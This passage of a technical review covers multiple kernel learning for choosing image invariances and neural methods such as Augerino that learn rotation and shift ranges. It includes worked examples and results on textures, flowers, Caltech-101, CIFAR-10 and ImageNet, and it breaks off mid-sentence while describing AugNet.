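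The support weights α also depend on d, but the gradient is computed with them held fixed. This is correct because α already maximises the bracketed expression, so the small change in α when d changes has no first-order effect on the maximum. The argument requires the best α to be unique, which is true if every table of similarities is strictly positive definite. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues note that adding a small constant to the diagonal of each table ensures this.

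Varma and Babu set out the algorithm in full and say that it is virtually unchanged from the 2007 version:

1. Choose starting values for the kernel weights d.
2. Add up the kernels with these weights, and train an ordinary support vector machine to obtain α.
3. Compute the gradient for each kernel and move each weight a small step in the opposite direction.
4. Set any negative weight to zero. This is the projection in "projected gradient descent".
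5. Repeat from step 2 until the weights stop changing or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The Armijo rule sets the length of each step. It accepts a step only if it lowers the objective enough, and otherwise tries a shorter one. For fixed α the bracketed expression is linear in d, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so the descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best solution.

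Each round requires training a support vector machine, but any existing solver can be used. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues use a related algorithm and start each solve from the previous round's α, which makes training very fast when the kernel weights have changed only slightly.

Chapelle, Vapnik and colleagues (2002), in *Choosing Multiple Parameters for Support Vector Machines*, had already used gradient descent on kernel parameters to minimise estimates of the error on new data. Varma and Ray instead minimise the training objective itself and rely on the wide margin and the penalty to protect against overfitting. This objective does not use images from any source other than the training data.

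The same algorithm works for other ways of combining kernels. Varma and Babu multiply them, which gives K(x, z) = exp(−Σ_k d_k f_k(x, z)). The weight d_k takes the place of γ_k and controls how sensitive the kernel is to descriptor k. When d_k is zero, the kernel ignores that descriptor. Two images count as similar only if they are close in every descriptor with a substantial weight, whereas in a sum of kernels they can be far apart in one descriptor and still gain similarity from another.

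They compared the product and the sum of kernels on classifying 1,755 small photographs of faces as male or female, with a separate kernel for each of the 252 pixels. Using only the ten highest-ranked pixels, the product reached 88.7% accuracy and the sum 80.8%. With the number of pixels each method selected, the product reached 95.5% using about 70 pixels and the sum 91.6% using about 146. The training problem for the product is no longer convex, so training is not guaranteed to reach the best solution.

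### A toy case with four training images

An example that can be solved by hand shows how the training data determine the choice of invariance. Suppose the training set contains one upright and one rotated image from each of two classes. Under a given kernel, every image has similarity 1 to itself, similarity w to the other image of its class, and similarity b to each image of the other class.

The four images play the same part in the problem, so all four support weights equal the same number, a. The sum in the gradient then contains four self-similarities, four terms +w and eight terms −b, because it counts each pair in both orders:

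α′YK_kYα = 4a² (1 + w − 2b).

Call 1 + w − 2b the score s_k of the kernel. If C is large enough, the support vector machine chooses a = 1 / Σ_k d_k s_k, and the objective becomes

T(d) = 2 / (Σ_k d_k s_k) + σ Σ_k d_k.

The penalty depends only on the total weight. The other term is smallest when all the weight goes to the kernel with the highest score, so the method selects that kernel and sets the other's weight to zero.

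The non-invariant kernel gives any two different images a low similarity. The rotation-invariant kernel gives upright and rotated images of the same class a similarity of 0.95. The similarity it gives images of different classes depends on the task, and is low if the shapes are easy to tell apart and higher if they are easily confused, as 4s and 9s are.

| Kernel | w | b | Score 1 + w − 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
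| Non-invariant | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Rotation-invariant, easy pair | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.55 |
| Rotation-invariant, confusable pair | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

The rotation-invariant kernel has the higher score on the easy pair and receives all the weight, while the non-invariant kernel does so on the confusable pair. The choice switches when b passes 0.475, where the two scores are equal. Rotation affects the images equally in both tasks, and the invariant kernel removes its effect equally well, so the choice changes only because that kernel also makes the confusable classes look alike. The choice also depends on the rotated images being in the training set, since w measures their similarity to the upright ones.

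With σ = 0.4 and both weights starting at 1, the algorithm reaches these solutions step by step. On the easy pair, Σ_k d_k s_k is 2.55, so a is about 0.39. The gradient is then about 0.09 for the non-invariant kernel and −0.08 for the invariant one, so the non-invariant kernel's weight falls and the invariant kernel's rises. The final weights are 0 for the non-invariant kernel and about 1.80 for the invariant one. At that point the gradient for the non-invariant kernel is still positive, about 0.14, so giving it any weight would make the objective worse. On the confusable pair, both weights rise at first, but the non-invariant kernel's rises faster. The final weights are about 2.24 for the non-invariant kernel and 0 for the invariant one.

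Real training sets lack this symmetry, and the best solution can give several kernels a positive weight. As one kernel gains weight, the images it separates poorly tend to receive larger support weights. A kernel that separates those images well then has a larger sum in its gradient and may receive a positive weight too. If there are no extra constraints, half this sum at the solution equals σ_k for every kernel in use and is at most σ_k for every kernel left out.

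### Textures

Varma and Ray tested the method on the UIUC textures, which Zhang and colleagues call UIUCTex. The dataset has 25 classes of material with 40 photographs each, taken from very different viewpoints, and some of the fabrics are folded or crumpled. Varma and Ray trained on 20 photographs per class, tested on the other 20, and repeated this for 20 random splits. They trained a separate classifier, with its own kernel weights, for each of the 300 pairs of classes, and assigned each test image to the class that won the most pairwise votes.

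The experiments used eight base descriptors, two of which came from fractal measurements of the texture. One of these is invariant to bi-Lipschitz transformations, which may bend and stretch the image as long as the distance between any two points changes only by a bounded factor. These transformations include changes of perspective and, approximately, the crumpling of cloth. The table gives the mean accuracy over the splits, in per cent, and the spread between splits.

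| Descriptor | Invariance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw patch | None | 91.46 ± 1.13 |
| Filters | None | 91.16 ± 1.05 |
| Filters | Scale | 87.04 ± 1.57 |
| Filters | Rotation | 96.69 ± 0.74 |
| Filters | Rotation and scale | 95.12 ± 0.95 |
| Fractal | Rotation | 97.24 ± 0.76 |
| Fractal | Bi-Lipschitz | 97.19 ± 0.52 |
| Patch turned to its main direction | Rotation | 98.18 ± 0.43 |
| All eight, equal weights | Mixed | 96.79 ± 0.86 |
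| All eight, learned weights | Mixed | 98.76 ± 0.64 |

The filter rows isolate the effect of invariance best, because the filters stay the same and only the maximum changes. Rotation invariance raises the score by more than five points. Scale invariance lowers it by about four points on its own, and by about one and a half when added to rotation invariance. An engineer who knew only that the viewpoints vary widely might well have chosen the more invariant descriptor.

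The learned weights were 0.58 percentage points more accurate than the best single descriptor, the rotation-invariant patch, a difference of about three of the 500 test images. This gain is within the spread between splits, so the experiment does not establish that the mix is more accurate than the patch alone. But only the test results show that the patch is the best single descriptor. The method at least came close to the patch's accuracy without anyone having to select it, even though the set also contained four descriptors with accuracies of about 95% or less. The method usually gave the scale-invariant and non-invariant descriptors a weight of zero. Equal weights use these descriptors in every decision, and the learned mix was more accurate than equal weights in each of the 20 splits.

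The learned weights differed between pairs of classes. Classes 23 and 3 both vary widely in appearance, and the classifier for this pair used only the bi-Lipschitz descriptor. Class 7 varies mainly by rotation. To separate it from class 23, the method gave rotation invariance a weight of 1.46 and bi-Lipschitz invariance a weight of 0.22. Varma and Ray attribute the small bi-Lipschitz weight to class 23, because the classifier would otherwise get some of that class's images wrong. For classes 7 and 4, which both vary mainly by rotation, the method used only rotation invariance.

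They also varied the number of training images for two pairs of classes (10 vs. 25 and 8 vs. 15). With few images, the method gave more weight to the bi-Lipschitz descriptor. As the training set grew, it shifted weight to the less invariant descriptor, which ignores only rotation and scale. This agrees with their argument about the digits and with the regression example, where an imposed invariance lowered the expected error only when examples were scarce. The evidence is thin because it covers only two of the 300 pairs and shows how the weights changed, but not the accuracy each choice would have produced.

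### Flowers

The Oxford flowers collection has 17 kinds of flower with 80 photographs each. Here the base descriptors measured shape, colour and texture. Varma and Ray treat these as different invariances too, because an ideal colour descriptor is sensitive to colour but not to shape or texture. They trained on 40 photographs of each kind and tested on 20, again over 20 random splits, with one classifier for each of the 136 pairs of kinds.

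On the flower images, shape alone reached 68.88% accuracy, colour 59.71% and texture 59.00%. The learned mix reached 80.49%, with a spread of 1.97 points across splits. Its gain of 11.61 points over shape alone is far larger than that spread, unlike the gain on textures. Combining descriptors helped much more here because no single descriptor suits every pair of flowers, whereas on textures one descriptor was already 98% accurate.

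The weights for particular pairs are easy to relate to the photographs:

| Pair | Shape | Colour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dandelions and wild tulips | 3.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Dandelions and crocuses | 0.42 | 2.46 | 0 |
| Cowslips and irises | 1.48 | 2.00 | 1.36 |

Dandelions and wild tulips are both yellow, so the classifier ignores colour when separating them. Crocuses vary too much in shape for shape to be reliable, but most differ from dandelions in colour. Varma and Ray suggest that shape keeps a small weight because some crocuses also have yellow in them. Irises can be yellow like cowslips, and the classifier for that pair needs all three descriptors. Dandelions appear in two of these pairs with nearly opposite weights, so the appropriate invariance depends on both classes in the pair.

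A descriptor can be informative and still get a weight of zero. On its own, texture was almost as accurate as colour, yet it had the largest weight in only two of the 136 pairs (1.47%). Varma and Ray think this is because texture and shape overlap, since both rely on edges, and the penalty discourages giving weight to both. When they used the constraint Ad ≥ p to force the texture weights above the colour weights, accuracy rose slightly to 81.12%, well within the spread. Quite different weights can therefore perform equally well, which limits what an engineer can conclude from them about the task.

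Varma and Ray also did better in every split of the flowers than another earlier MKL method, by Bach and colleagues, which reached 77.84%. However, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues prove that their version of MKL with weights summing to 1 is equivalent to the formulation behind Bach's method, and Gehler and Nowozin found that this version agrees with Varma and Ray's penalty when C is large. The gap may therefore come from settings, such as C or a preset scaling of the kernels, or from how precisely each program solved the problem. Varma and Ray also reported results on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, but Gehler and Nowozin describe those results as erroneous.

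With only three descriptors, Varma and Ray could also search for the best weights by trying many combinations on the 20 validation photographs per flower. Searching separately for each pair of flowers overfitted, because a pair has only 40 validation photographs and several combinations can tie for first place. Depending on how they broke the ties, overall accuracy could be as low as 60%. When they made all 136 classifiers share one set of weights, the search reached 80.62%, practically the same as the 80.49% from learning separate weights for each pair. So although the learned weights differed widely and sensibly between pairs, they did not measurably improve accuracy over one well-chosen shared set. In practice, learning had the advantage that it needed no validation photographs and remained feasible with many more descriptors.

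Each experiment randomly split one collection of images into training and test sets, so the results do not test distribution shift. The effect of a shift would depend on both the change and the pair of flowers being classified. If a new camera rendered every colour differently, the classifier for dandelions and wild tulips could still rely on shape. The classifier for dandelions and crocuses puts most of its weight on colour, because colour was reliable in its training photographs.

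## Comparing the learned mix with a plain average

Unlike a single-kernel classifier, a classifier with learned kernel weights uses several descriptors and fits their weights to the training data. On the flowers, Varma and Ray's learned mix was 11.61 points more accurate than shape alone. Some of that gain would have come from adding colour and texture with any sensible weights. Measuring what learning the weights contributes requires training the same support vector machine on the same kernels with fixed weights.

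Gehler and Nowozin made this comparison in 2009 with two fixed combinations. For F kernels, the average is

K(x, z) = (1/F) Σ_m K_m(x, z),

and the product is

K(x, z) = (Π_m K_m(x, z))^(1/F).

If two photographs have a similarity of 0.9 in colour and 0.1 in shape, the average is 0.5 and the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is 0.3. Each kernel is the exponential of a negative scaled distance, so the geometric mean is the exponential of the negative average of the scaled distances. Using it amounts to adding up the distances, as Zhang and colleagues had done.

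Gehler and Nowozin also compare every combination with the best single kernel. They select that kernel by cross-validation, which means training on one part of the data, measuring accuracy on the rest, and repeating with different parts. A combination method can put all its weight on one kernel, so it should never do worse than the best single kernel.

### Seven flower features and fifty noise kernels

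Gehler and Nowozin used the Oxford flowers with three predefined splits. They used seven features, while Varma and Ray used three. The features include colour, shape, texture, and SIFT descriptors taken inside the flower and along its boundary. They chose the penalty constant C for each method using validation photographs. The times below cover choosing the settings, training and testing.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
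|---|---|---|
| Best single feature (SIFT inside the flower) | 70.6 ± 1.6 | 4 |
| Average | 84.9 ± 1.9 | 10 |
| Product | 85.5 ± 1.2 | 2 |
| MKL | 85.2 ± 1.5 | 97 or 152, depending on the solver |

Combining the features added more than 14 points, but learning their weights gave no measurable further gain. Each test set has 340 photographs, so the 0.3-point difference between MKL and the average amounts to one photograph. MKL took 10 to 15 times as long as the average and roughly 50 to 75 times as long as the product.

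They then added up to 50 kernels computed from random numbers unrelated to the photographs. The accuracy of the average and the product dropped severely, while MKL was very robust. With 50 noise kernels, an average gives the seven real features only 7/57, or about 12%, of the total weight. MKL can discard the noise because a random kernel gives similar scores, on average, to images of the same class and images of different classes. These scores largely cancel in the sum used to compute the gradient, so MKL gives the weight to the informative kernels.

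This protection has a drawback if the data later change. A kernel can look useless because the training images lack the variation it handles. Suppose all the training 4s and 9s are upright. The non-invariant kernel gives two digits of the same class a similarity of 0.9 and two of different classes 0.3, while the rotation-invariant kernel gives 0.95 and 0.6. Under the score from the four-image example, 1 + w − 2b, the non-invariant kernel scores 1.3 against 0.75 and receives all the weight. If the camera is later turned so far that, under this kernel, a new 4 is equally dissimilar to the training 4s and 9s, the classifier can only guess. An equal mix would still separate the classes, because it keeps half of the invariant kernel's 0.35 gap between same-class and different-class similarity. The average therefore helps protect against shifts absent from the training data, provided the candidates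 include a kernel that handles them.

### Caltech-101 and the error in the original results

Varma and Ray's Caltech-101 results are no evidence for learned weights. Gehler and Nowozin reject them in a footnote, together with results by Bosch, Zisserman and Munoz, whose descriptors Varma and Ray had used. Gehler and Nowozin do not say there what went wrong. In his list of publications, *Manik Varma*, Varma also acknowledges a problem by referring readers to errata on the Caltech experiments. The abstract that Microsoft hosts for Varma and Ray contains the original claim of state-of-the-art accuracy without a correction, so a reader who finds the paper there could easily rely on that claim.

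Gehler and Nowozin's own tests on Caltech-101 used between 5 and 30 training images per class. Several of their kernels came from a spatial pyramid, which describes an image as a whole and then on finer and finer grids. When they combined four pyramid levels of one SIFT feature, MKL was less accurate than the average, the product and even the best single kernel. With four levels of a feature that records edge directions, MKL was more accurate than both the average and the product. With eight kernels from different kinds of feature, every combination clearly improved on the best single kernel, but the average and the product were again more accurate than MKL.

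When they combined all 39 of their kernels, MKL performed about as well as the fixed combinations. With 15 training images per class, MKL took about 23 minutes to train, while a support vector machine on one kernel took about 5 seconds.

### When learned weights help

In the texture experiment, equal weights did worse than both the learned weights and the best single descriptor. This seems to contradict the results above, but it probably happened because the texture candidates varied more in quality. On the textures, the scale-invariant filters made about seven times as many errors as the best descriptor, and two non-invariant descriptors made more than four times as many. On the flowers, the worst of the seven features made only 1.4 times as many errors as the best. Gehler and Nowozin likewise say the fixed combinations succeeded because the kernels were already discriminative on their own.

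A descriptor that is less accurate on its own may still be worth including, because it may correct errors that a stronger one makes. The two pyramid experiments also show that the outcome can vary between sets of kernels of the same general kind. An engineer who is unsure which candidates are useful has good reason to try MKL, but also needs to run the plain average to know whether the learned weights helped.

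The best single kernel can also be hard to beat. *Infinite Kernel Learning* (Gehler and Nowozin, 2008) compared it with MKL on 18 benchmark datasets. The candidates were kernels of the form exp(−θ² · squared distance), with 10 or 13 values of θ depending on the dataset. Cross-validation selected one kernel for a support vector machine, while MKL could mix them all. The single kernel had the lower average error on ten datasets, tied on three and had the higher error on five, though most differences were small. On a breast-cancer dataset, its error was 25.9% and MKL's was 27.9%.

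Like γ in the earlier kernels, θ controls how much variation the classifier tolerates. Gehler and Nowozin conclude that cross-validation seems to choose such a setting better than minimising the MKL objective does. Unlike the MKL objective, cross-validation measures errors on examples that the classifier did not train on.

Their 2009 study uses this idea to fit the weights of several features. The method, LP-β, trains a separate support vector machine for each kernel and uses cross-validation to get each machine's predictions on training images held out from its training. It then chooses one weight per kernel so that the weighted predictions score the correct class above the others by the widest possible margin. LP-β reached 85.5% on the flowers, no better than the product, but it was the most accurate method on Caltech-101, with 77.7% from 30 training images per class.

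Training the classifiers separately can also fail. On the photographs of faces, Varma and Babu trained one support vector machine per pixel and combined them with AdaBoost, a standard method for weighting many weak classifiers. This reached 76.3%, while learning the weights and classifier together reached 91.6% with a sum of kernels. They attribute the failure to the classifiers already being fixed, so the weights could not influence them. A single pixel carries little information about a face, whereas each of Gehler and Nowozin's features could classify many images by itself. Joint training is therefore probably more important when the candidates are useful only in combination.

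### Reading a weight as an invariance

Varma and Ray hoped that the weights would also explain the task. They plotted the weights from all the flower pairs that involve bluebells and found a pattern similar to the one for crocuses. The weights for sunflowers and daisies were also similar to each other. They suggested that similar weights reveal related tasks, so the weights learned for one task could guide the choice of weights for another.

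Gehler and Nowozin say that the usual practice of treating a feature's weight as its importance is misleading when there are many classes. Their average gave all seven flower features equal weight, LP-β used only three, and MKL used every feature for at least one class, yet all three methods were about 85% accurate. One could conclude from the average that all the features matter equally, or from LP-β that four of them don't matter.

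Separate weights for each class are even harder to interpret. They are also harder to fit, as the overfitting in Varma and Ray's pair-by-pair search showed. Gehler and Nowozin tried a per-class version of LP-β, which had to fit 119 weights on the flowers instead of 7. Its accuracy there was 85.4%, practically unchanged, but it tended to do worse across their experiments. They think it needs more training data.

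Different weights can work equally well, and one reason is that features are correlated. If a list contains the same kernel twice, only the sum of the two weights affects the classifier, so weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as 0.5 and 0.5. If the kernels in the four-image example are near copies with scores of 1.55 and 1.54, MKL puts all the weight on the first, and a slightly different training set could make it choose the second. A weight of zero may therefore mean only that another descriptor already supplies the information, as shape probably did for texture on the flowers.

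The size of a weight also depends on the kernel's scale. Kernel k adds 2d_k(1 − K_k) to the squared distance between two images. If one kernel gives a pair a similarity of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, the first needs a weight of 6 to add as much as the second does with a weight of 1. A larger weight on shape than on colour therefore has no clear meaning unless we know how the similarities are distributed.

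A more reliable way to find out whether a task needs an invariance is to remove the kernel that provides it, retrain, and measure accuracy on held-out images. If accuracy does not fall, the remaining kernels are sufficient for that collection. To find out whether they are also sufficient after a shift, the engineer needs test images that contain the shift.

### Multiplying the kernels

A weighted sum of kernels limits how the inputs can interact. Suppose the two inputs are the row and column of a chessboard square, the class is the square's color, and each input has its own kernel. A classifier built on the weighted sum computes a function of the row plus a function of the column. For any four squares where two rows meet two columns, its values on one diagonal must therefore have the same total as its values on the other. If one diagonal is black and the other white, the classifier cannot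 give both black squares positive values and both white squares negative ones.

Gehler and Nowozin tested such a pattern in *Infinite Kernel Learning*, with 300 training points and 18 additional inputs of pure noise. Their method searches continuously through product kernels like those of Varma and Babu, with a separate sensitivity for each input. It found a single kernel that used the two relevant inputs, and it classified a separate test set perfectly.

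On real data, the same freedom sometimes helped and sometimes caused overfitting. On Splice, a dataset with 60 inputs, the ordinary support vector machine had an error of 10.6%. MKL with extra kernels for each input lowered it to 6.0%, and the search over products lowered it to 3.1%. But on a heart-disease dataset with 13 inputs and only 170 training examples, the search over products raised the error from 15.2% to 20.1%. Choosing a separate sensitivity for each input is a much larger search than choosing one for all of them, and a small training set may have too few examples to do it reliably.

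Varma and Babu's product version of MKL gives up the guarantee of finding the best solution. They report its accuracy with learned weights and with equal weights, whose common value they chose by cross-validation. This comparison separates the effect of learning the weights from the effect of the product. The table gives the results in per cent for the faces and five small benchmark datasets.

| Dataset | Sum, equal | Sum, learned | Product, equal | Product, learned | Inputs kept by the learned product |
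|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 92.6 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 95.5 | 70 of 252 |
| Ionosphere | 89.9 | 88.1 | 94.6 | 94.4 | 17 of 34 |
| Parkinsons | 87.3 | 88.3 | 91.0 | 92.7 | 9 of 22 |
| Musk | 90.2 | 88.2 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 58 of 166 |
| Sonar | 82.9 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 82.3 | 20 of 60 |
| Wpbc | 72.1 | 69.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 17 of 34 |

With equal weights, replacing the sum with the product raised accuracy on all six datasets, by 1.7 to 4.9 points. Learning the sum's weights instead of keeping them equal lowered accuracy on five datasets. Learning the product's weights raised accuracy on three and lowered it on three, and on the benchmark datasets many of these differences are within the variation between splits. Varma and Babu conclude that the learned product is about as accurate as the equal-weight one and that its advantage is that it uses far fewer inputs.

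That advantage matters if each descriptor takes a lot of computation, but a descriptor can be skipped only if every class leaves it out. Gehler and Nowozin point out that MKL with a separate classifier for each class almost always uses every feature for at least one class. LP-β shares its weights across classes, and on Caltech-101 it needed only 7 of the 39 kernels.

### Weights between sparse and equal

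Varma and Ray's penalty favours a few kernels, which is a poor fit if the best mixture uses many. Non-sparse MKL changes the limit on the weights so that several related kernels can share them. One version, the subject of *On the Benefits and the Limits of ℓp-norm Multiple Kernel Learning* (2011), limits the sum of the weights raised to a power p:

Σ_k d_k^p ≤ 1, with every d_k ≥ 0.

With p = 1, this is the limit on the sum of the weights. In the four-image example, the best weights maximise Σ_k d_k s_k, where s_k is the score of kernel k. When p is greater than 1, each weight is proportional to s_k^(1/(p − 1)).

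For the easy pair, the non-invariant kernel had a score of 1.0 and the rotation-invariant kernel 1.55. The invariant kernel receives 99% of the total weight with p = 1.1, 61% with p = 2 and 54% with p = 4, and its share approaches 50% as p grows. Increasing p thus moves the method from sparse MKL toward the plain average, and p can be chosen on a validation set. When p = 2, two nearly identical kernels with scores of 1.55 and 1.54 receive almost equal weights, so small changes in the training set no longer switch all the weight from one to the other.

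Varma and Babu's algorithm also accepts penalties other than the linear one. On Liver, a medical dataset with only six inputs, they penalised the squares of the weights because they saw no reason to discard inputs. Accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 65.9% for SimpleMKL, but part of the gain may come from using a product instead of a sum. On Pima, which has eight inputs, the squared and linear penalties did about equally well.

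The paper describes another penalty, which grows with the squared distance between the weights and a preset list of values μ. These values could come from a related task. A positive value for the rotation-invariant kernel could keep it in the mix when the training images are upright, as the constraint Ad ≥ p could, but strong evidence against the kernel could still lower its weight.

All these methods need only a table of similarities between images, so the kernels can also come from frozen neural networks, which are trained networks that no longer change. One could build a kernel from each of several layers. *SEIS* found that invariance tends to rise with depth, so kernels from early and late layers would differ in how invariant they are. But the layers of one network build on one another, so their kernels are likely to be strongly correlated. The weight learned for each kernel would then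 be hard to interpret, and a plain average of the same kernels would be a natural baseline.

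## Learning the range of an invariance in a neural network

A neural network can directly learn an angle up to which it ignores rotation, whereas kernel weights do not set such a limit. Training rotates each image by a random angle before the network classifies it, and adjusts the maximum angle along with the network's weights. The training objective needs an extra term because ordinary training does not favor a larger maximum angle.

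### Why the training loss does not favour invariance

Restricting a network to be invariant cannot lower the smallest training loss it can reach. Suppose a training set contains 4s at ten angles. A flexible network can learn the ten versions separately, while a rotation-invariant one learns a single shape. Both can classify every training image correctly, with a loss close to zero. The invariant network does better only on a new 4 at an eleventh angle, which the training loss does not measure.

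Minimizing the training loss can reduce a learned invariance, because randomly rotated images are somewhat harder to fit. In *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers*, Rommel, Moreau and Gramfort (2022) trained a network with a learnable range of rotation using only the training loss, and the range shrank to zero.

One way to avoid the problem is to judge each range on validation images. AutoAugment, an automatic search for augmentations, does this, but it has to train many networks to compare the candidates. Rommel and colleagues put its search at 5,000 hours of computation.

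### How Augerino learns a range

Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, proposed a method that uses only the training data, which they named Augerino. It starts with an ordinary network f with weights w and averages its predictions over transformed copies of the input:

f̄(x) = E_g [f(gx; w)],

where E_g is the average over transformations g drawn at random from a range with limit θ. For rotation, the program draws a number ε uniformly between −1 and 1 and turns the image by εθ. Only ε is random, so the program can compute how the loss on a given sample would change if θ were slightly larger. It can therefore adjust θ by gradient descent, just as it adjusts the weights.

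The loss for an image x with label y is

L(θ, w) = E_g [ℓ(f(gx; w), y)] − λ‖θ‖²,

where ℓ is the ordinary loss and λ is a small positive constant. If there are several kinds of transformation, θ contains one limit for each, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The last term penalises narrow ranges. It pushes in the opposite direction to Varma and Ray's penalty, which lowers the weight of every kernel that contributes too little.

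Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Draw a random transformation within the current limits for each image, and apply it.
3. Compute the network's predictions and the loss L.
4. Move both w and θ a small step in the direction that lowers L.

One transformed copy per image is enough in training. Augerino averages the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, and the classification loss is linear in these logarithms, so the average loss over single copies equals the loss of the averaged prediction. At test time, the network averages over several copies to make its prediction more stable.

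For images, Benton and colleagues learn six limits at once, for horizontal and vertical shifts, rotation, enlargement, stretching and shearing. The method also has an equivariant version for tasks where the output should turn with the image. This version transforms the input, runs the network, undoes the transformation on the output and averages the results. On street scenes rotated by random angles, it labelled 69.8% of pixels correctly, compared with 68.7% for a network with standard augmentation.

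### Full, limited and no invariance

Benton and colleagues tested whether the method could learn three different amounts of rotation invariance. On handwritten digits rotated by arbitrary angles, the learned range grew to cover nearly all rotations, and accuracy was 98.9%. The digits included 6s and 9s, but handwritten 9s usually differ from upside-down 6s, so the lowest achievable error rate is evidently low.

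In the opposite case, the researchers rotated photographs of 30 people's faces by up to 90 degrees in either direction and trained the network to predict the angle. The learned range of extra rotation shrank to 0.003 radians, or less than 0.2 degrees. A network with full rotation invariance built in could not do this task.

The range shrinks because widening it adds more to the error than the penalty subtracts from the objective. If the program turns a face by an extra random angle of up to θ but keeps the old label, the network cannot separate the extra turn from the original angle. The extra turn therefore adds about θ²/3 to the mean squared error, with angles in radians. The penalty lowers the objective by λθ², so the total change is (1/3 − λ)θ². For the values of λ that Benton and colleagues used, between 0.01 and 0.1, the total change is smallest at θ = 0. If λ were larger than 1/3,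 the range would grow instead.

The test of limited-range invariance used pictures of two video-game characters, Mario and Iggy. Each picture was within 45 degrees of upright or within 45 degrees of upside down. Each of the four combinations of character and orientation had its own label, so the network had to ignore small rotations but not large ones. Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees in each direction, whether the range at the start of training was too narrow, too wide or about right.

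### Why the range stops at 45 degrees

The label changes when a character passes 90 degrees, so a picture that starts at 45 degrees can turn another 45 before its label becomes wrong. If the program rotates each picture by at most 45 degrees either way, upright pictures end up between −90 and 90 degrees and upside-down pictures end up in the other half of the circle. The two ranges meet but do not overlap, so the network can still fit every sample.

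With an added range of up to 60 degrees, some samples cross the line. A picture at 40 degrees crosses it if the program adds more than 50 degrees, which happens for 10 of the 120 degrees in the range. A picture at 20 degrees never does. Averaged over all starting angles, the share of samples with a wrong label is

(θ − 45)² / (180θ)

for a range θ between 45 and 90 degrees. This is 225/10,800, or about 2.1%, at 60 degrees and 12.5% at 90 degrees.

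| Added range (degrees) | Upright pictures reach | Samples with a wrong label | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 90 | 0% | 0 |
| 60 | 105 | 2.1% | 0.04 |
| 90 | 135 | 12.5% | 0.25 |

The last column is the average classification loss, computed with natural logarithms, of a network that fits the augmented pictures as well as possible. Such a network assigns probabilities according to how often each label occurs at a given angle. The loss is zero up to 45 degrees, so even a small penalty can widen the range that far. Beyond 45 degrees, the loss rises and opposes the penalty.

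The loss rises slowly at first, so the range should stop slightly above 45 degrees. With the published loss and a perfectly fitted network, it would stop at about 46 degrees for λ = 0.01, 48 degrees for λ = 0.05 and 54 degrees for λ = 0.1. This is consistent with Benton and colleagues' observation that the choice of λ hardly mattered. (At one point they give the limit as 90 degrees instead of 45, probably because they are measuring the full width from −45 to 45.)

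The learned range also depends on how far the training images were already turned. If all of them had been exactly upright or upside down, Augerino could have turned them up to 90 degrees without changing their correct labels. If they had already been tilted up to 80 degrees from those positions, it could have added only 10. Augerino therefore learns how much further it can turn the training images, not how far an upright object can turn before its label changes.

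Averaging over a limited range does not by itself make the predictions invariant, because turning the input also shifts the range of angles over which the network averages. For a new picture of Mario at 60 degrees, the network averages over copies between 15 and 105 degrees, and one sixth of them lie past the 90-degree line. The prediction is still correct because the network learned during training to give the same answer for upright pictures at all angles up to 90 degrees.

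### How much it helps on ordinary data

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Benton and colleagues report 90.60% accuracy without augmentation and 92.64% with a commonly used set of augmentations. Augerino reached 93.81% with four copies of each image in training, and 92.22% with one.

Augerino did less well against augmentations based on physics. Rotating or shifting a whole molecule should not change the energy a network predicts from the positions of its atoms. On one such energy, the average error was 52.7 millielectronvolts without augmentation, 38.3 with Augerino, and 36.5 with random rotations and shifts chosen by hand. The hand-chosen augmentation was also better on a second energy and with a second network. If the exact symmetry is known, learning it from the data therefore seems to have no advantage over imposing it.

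### Dependence on the penalty

Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, object that Augerino depends on how one expresses the range. For example, the penalty squares the range, and one radian is about 57 degrees, so switching from radians to degrees without changing λ makes the penalty more than 3,000 times stronger. Rotation at least has a natural unit. It is much less clear how to compare a rotation of 10 degrees with an enlargement of 10%, although the penalty adds the two together. Immer and colleagues also point out that choosing λ may require validation images, which Augerino was supposed to avoid.

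Bouchacourt and colleagues ran into this difficulty on ImageNet. They let Augerino learn only how far to shift the photographs horizontally and vertically, and stopped applying the penalty once a range reached half the width or height of the image.

| λ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.53 |
| 0.1 | 63.78 |
| 0.2 | 64.30 |
| 0.4 | 67.22 |
| 0.6 | 67.05 |
| 1.0 | 66.98 |

With a small λ, the method was hardly better than no augmentation (63.49%). With a larger one, it was about as accurate as a comparable network with hand-chosen shifts of up to 30% (67.08%). The ranges also depended strongly on λ and tended to grow until they reached the cut-off. So in these runs, the user's choice of λ and the cut-off determined much of what the method was meant to learn from the data.

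In the Mario task the loss is flat and then rises, so the range has a natural place to stop. If the loss instead rises smoothly from the start, say as cθ², the objective changes by (c − λ)θ². The range then shrinks to zero if λ is below c and grows to the cut-off if λ is above it. Shifting a photograph further removes a little more of the scene each time, so the loss may well rise smoothly in that case. This would explain the jump in accuracy between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4, although the jump does not prove it.

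When Bouchacourt and colleagues let the method learn enlargement as well as shifts, its best accuracy was lower than with shifts alone. The most accurate setting used almost only horizontal shifts. The method could have matched the shifts-only result by leaving the images at their original size, but training did not reach that solution. A fixed combination of shifts and enlargement reached 67.33% accuracy.

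### Choosing among more kinds of transformation

Rommel and colleagues extended the approach to transformations that Augerino cannot easily handle, such as shifting the frequencies in a recording. Their method, AugNet, adds layers in front of the network. Each layer applies several transformations to the input and mixes the results with weights w_q that add up to 1. Each transformation also has a magnitude μ_q, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the strongest version allowed). AugNet learns both the weights and the magnitudes.

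Augerino's penalty fails in this design. Applied to the Mario pictures, it let the layer put all its weight on a shift of size zero, which leaves the picture unchanged. The magnitudes of the other transformations could then grow as large as possible, which satisfied the penalty but had no effect on the picture because their weights were close to zero. AugNet instead rewards a large value of

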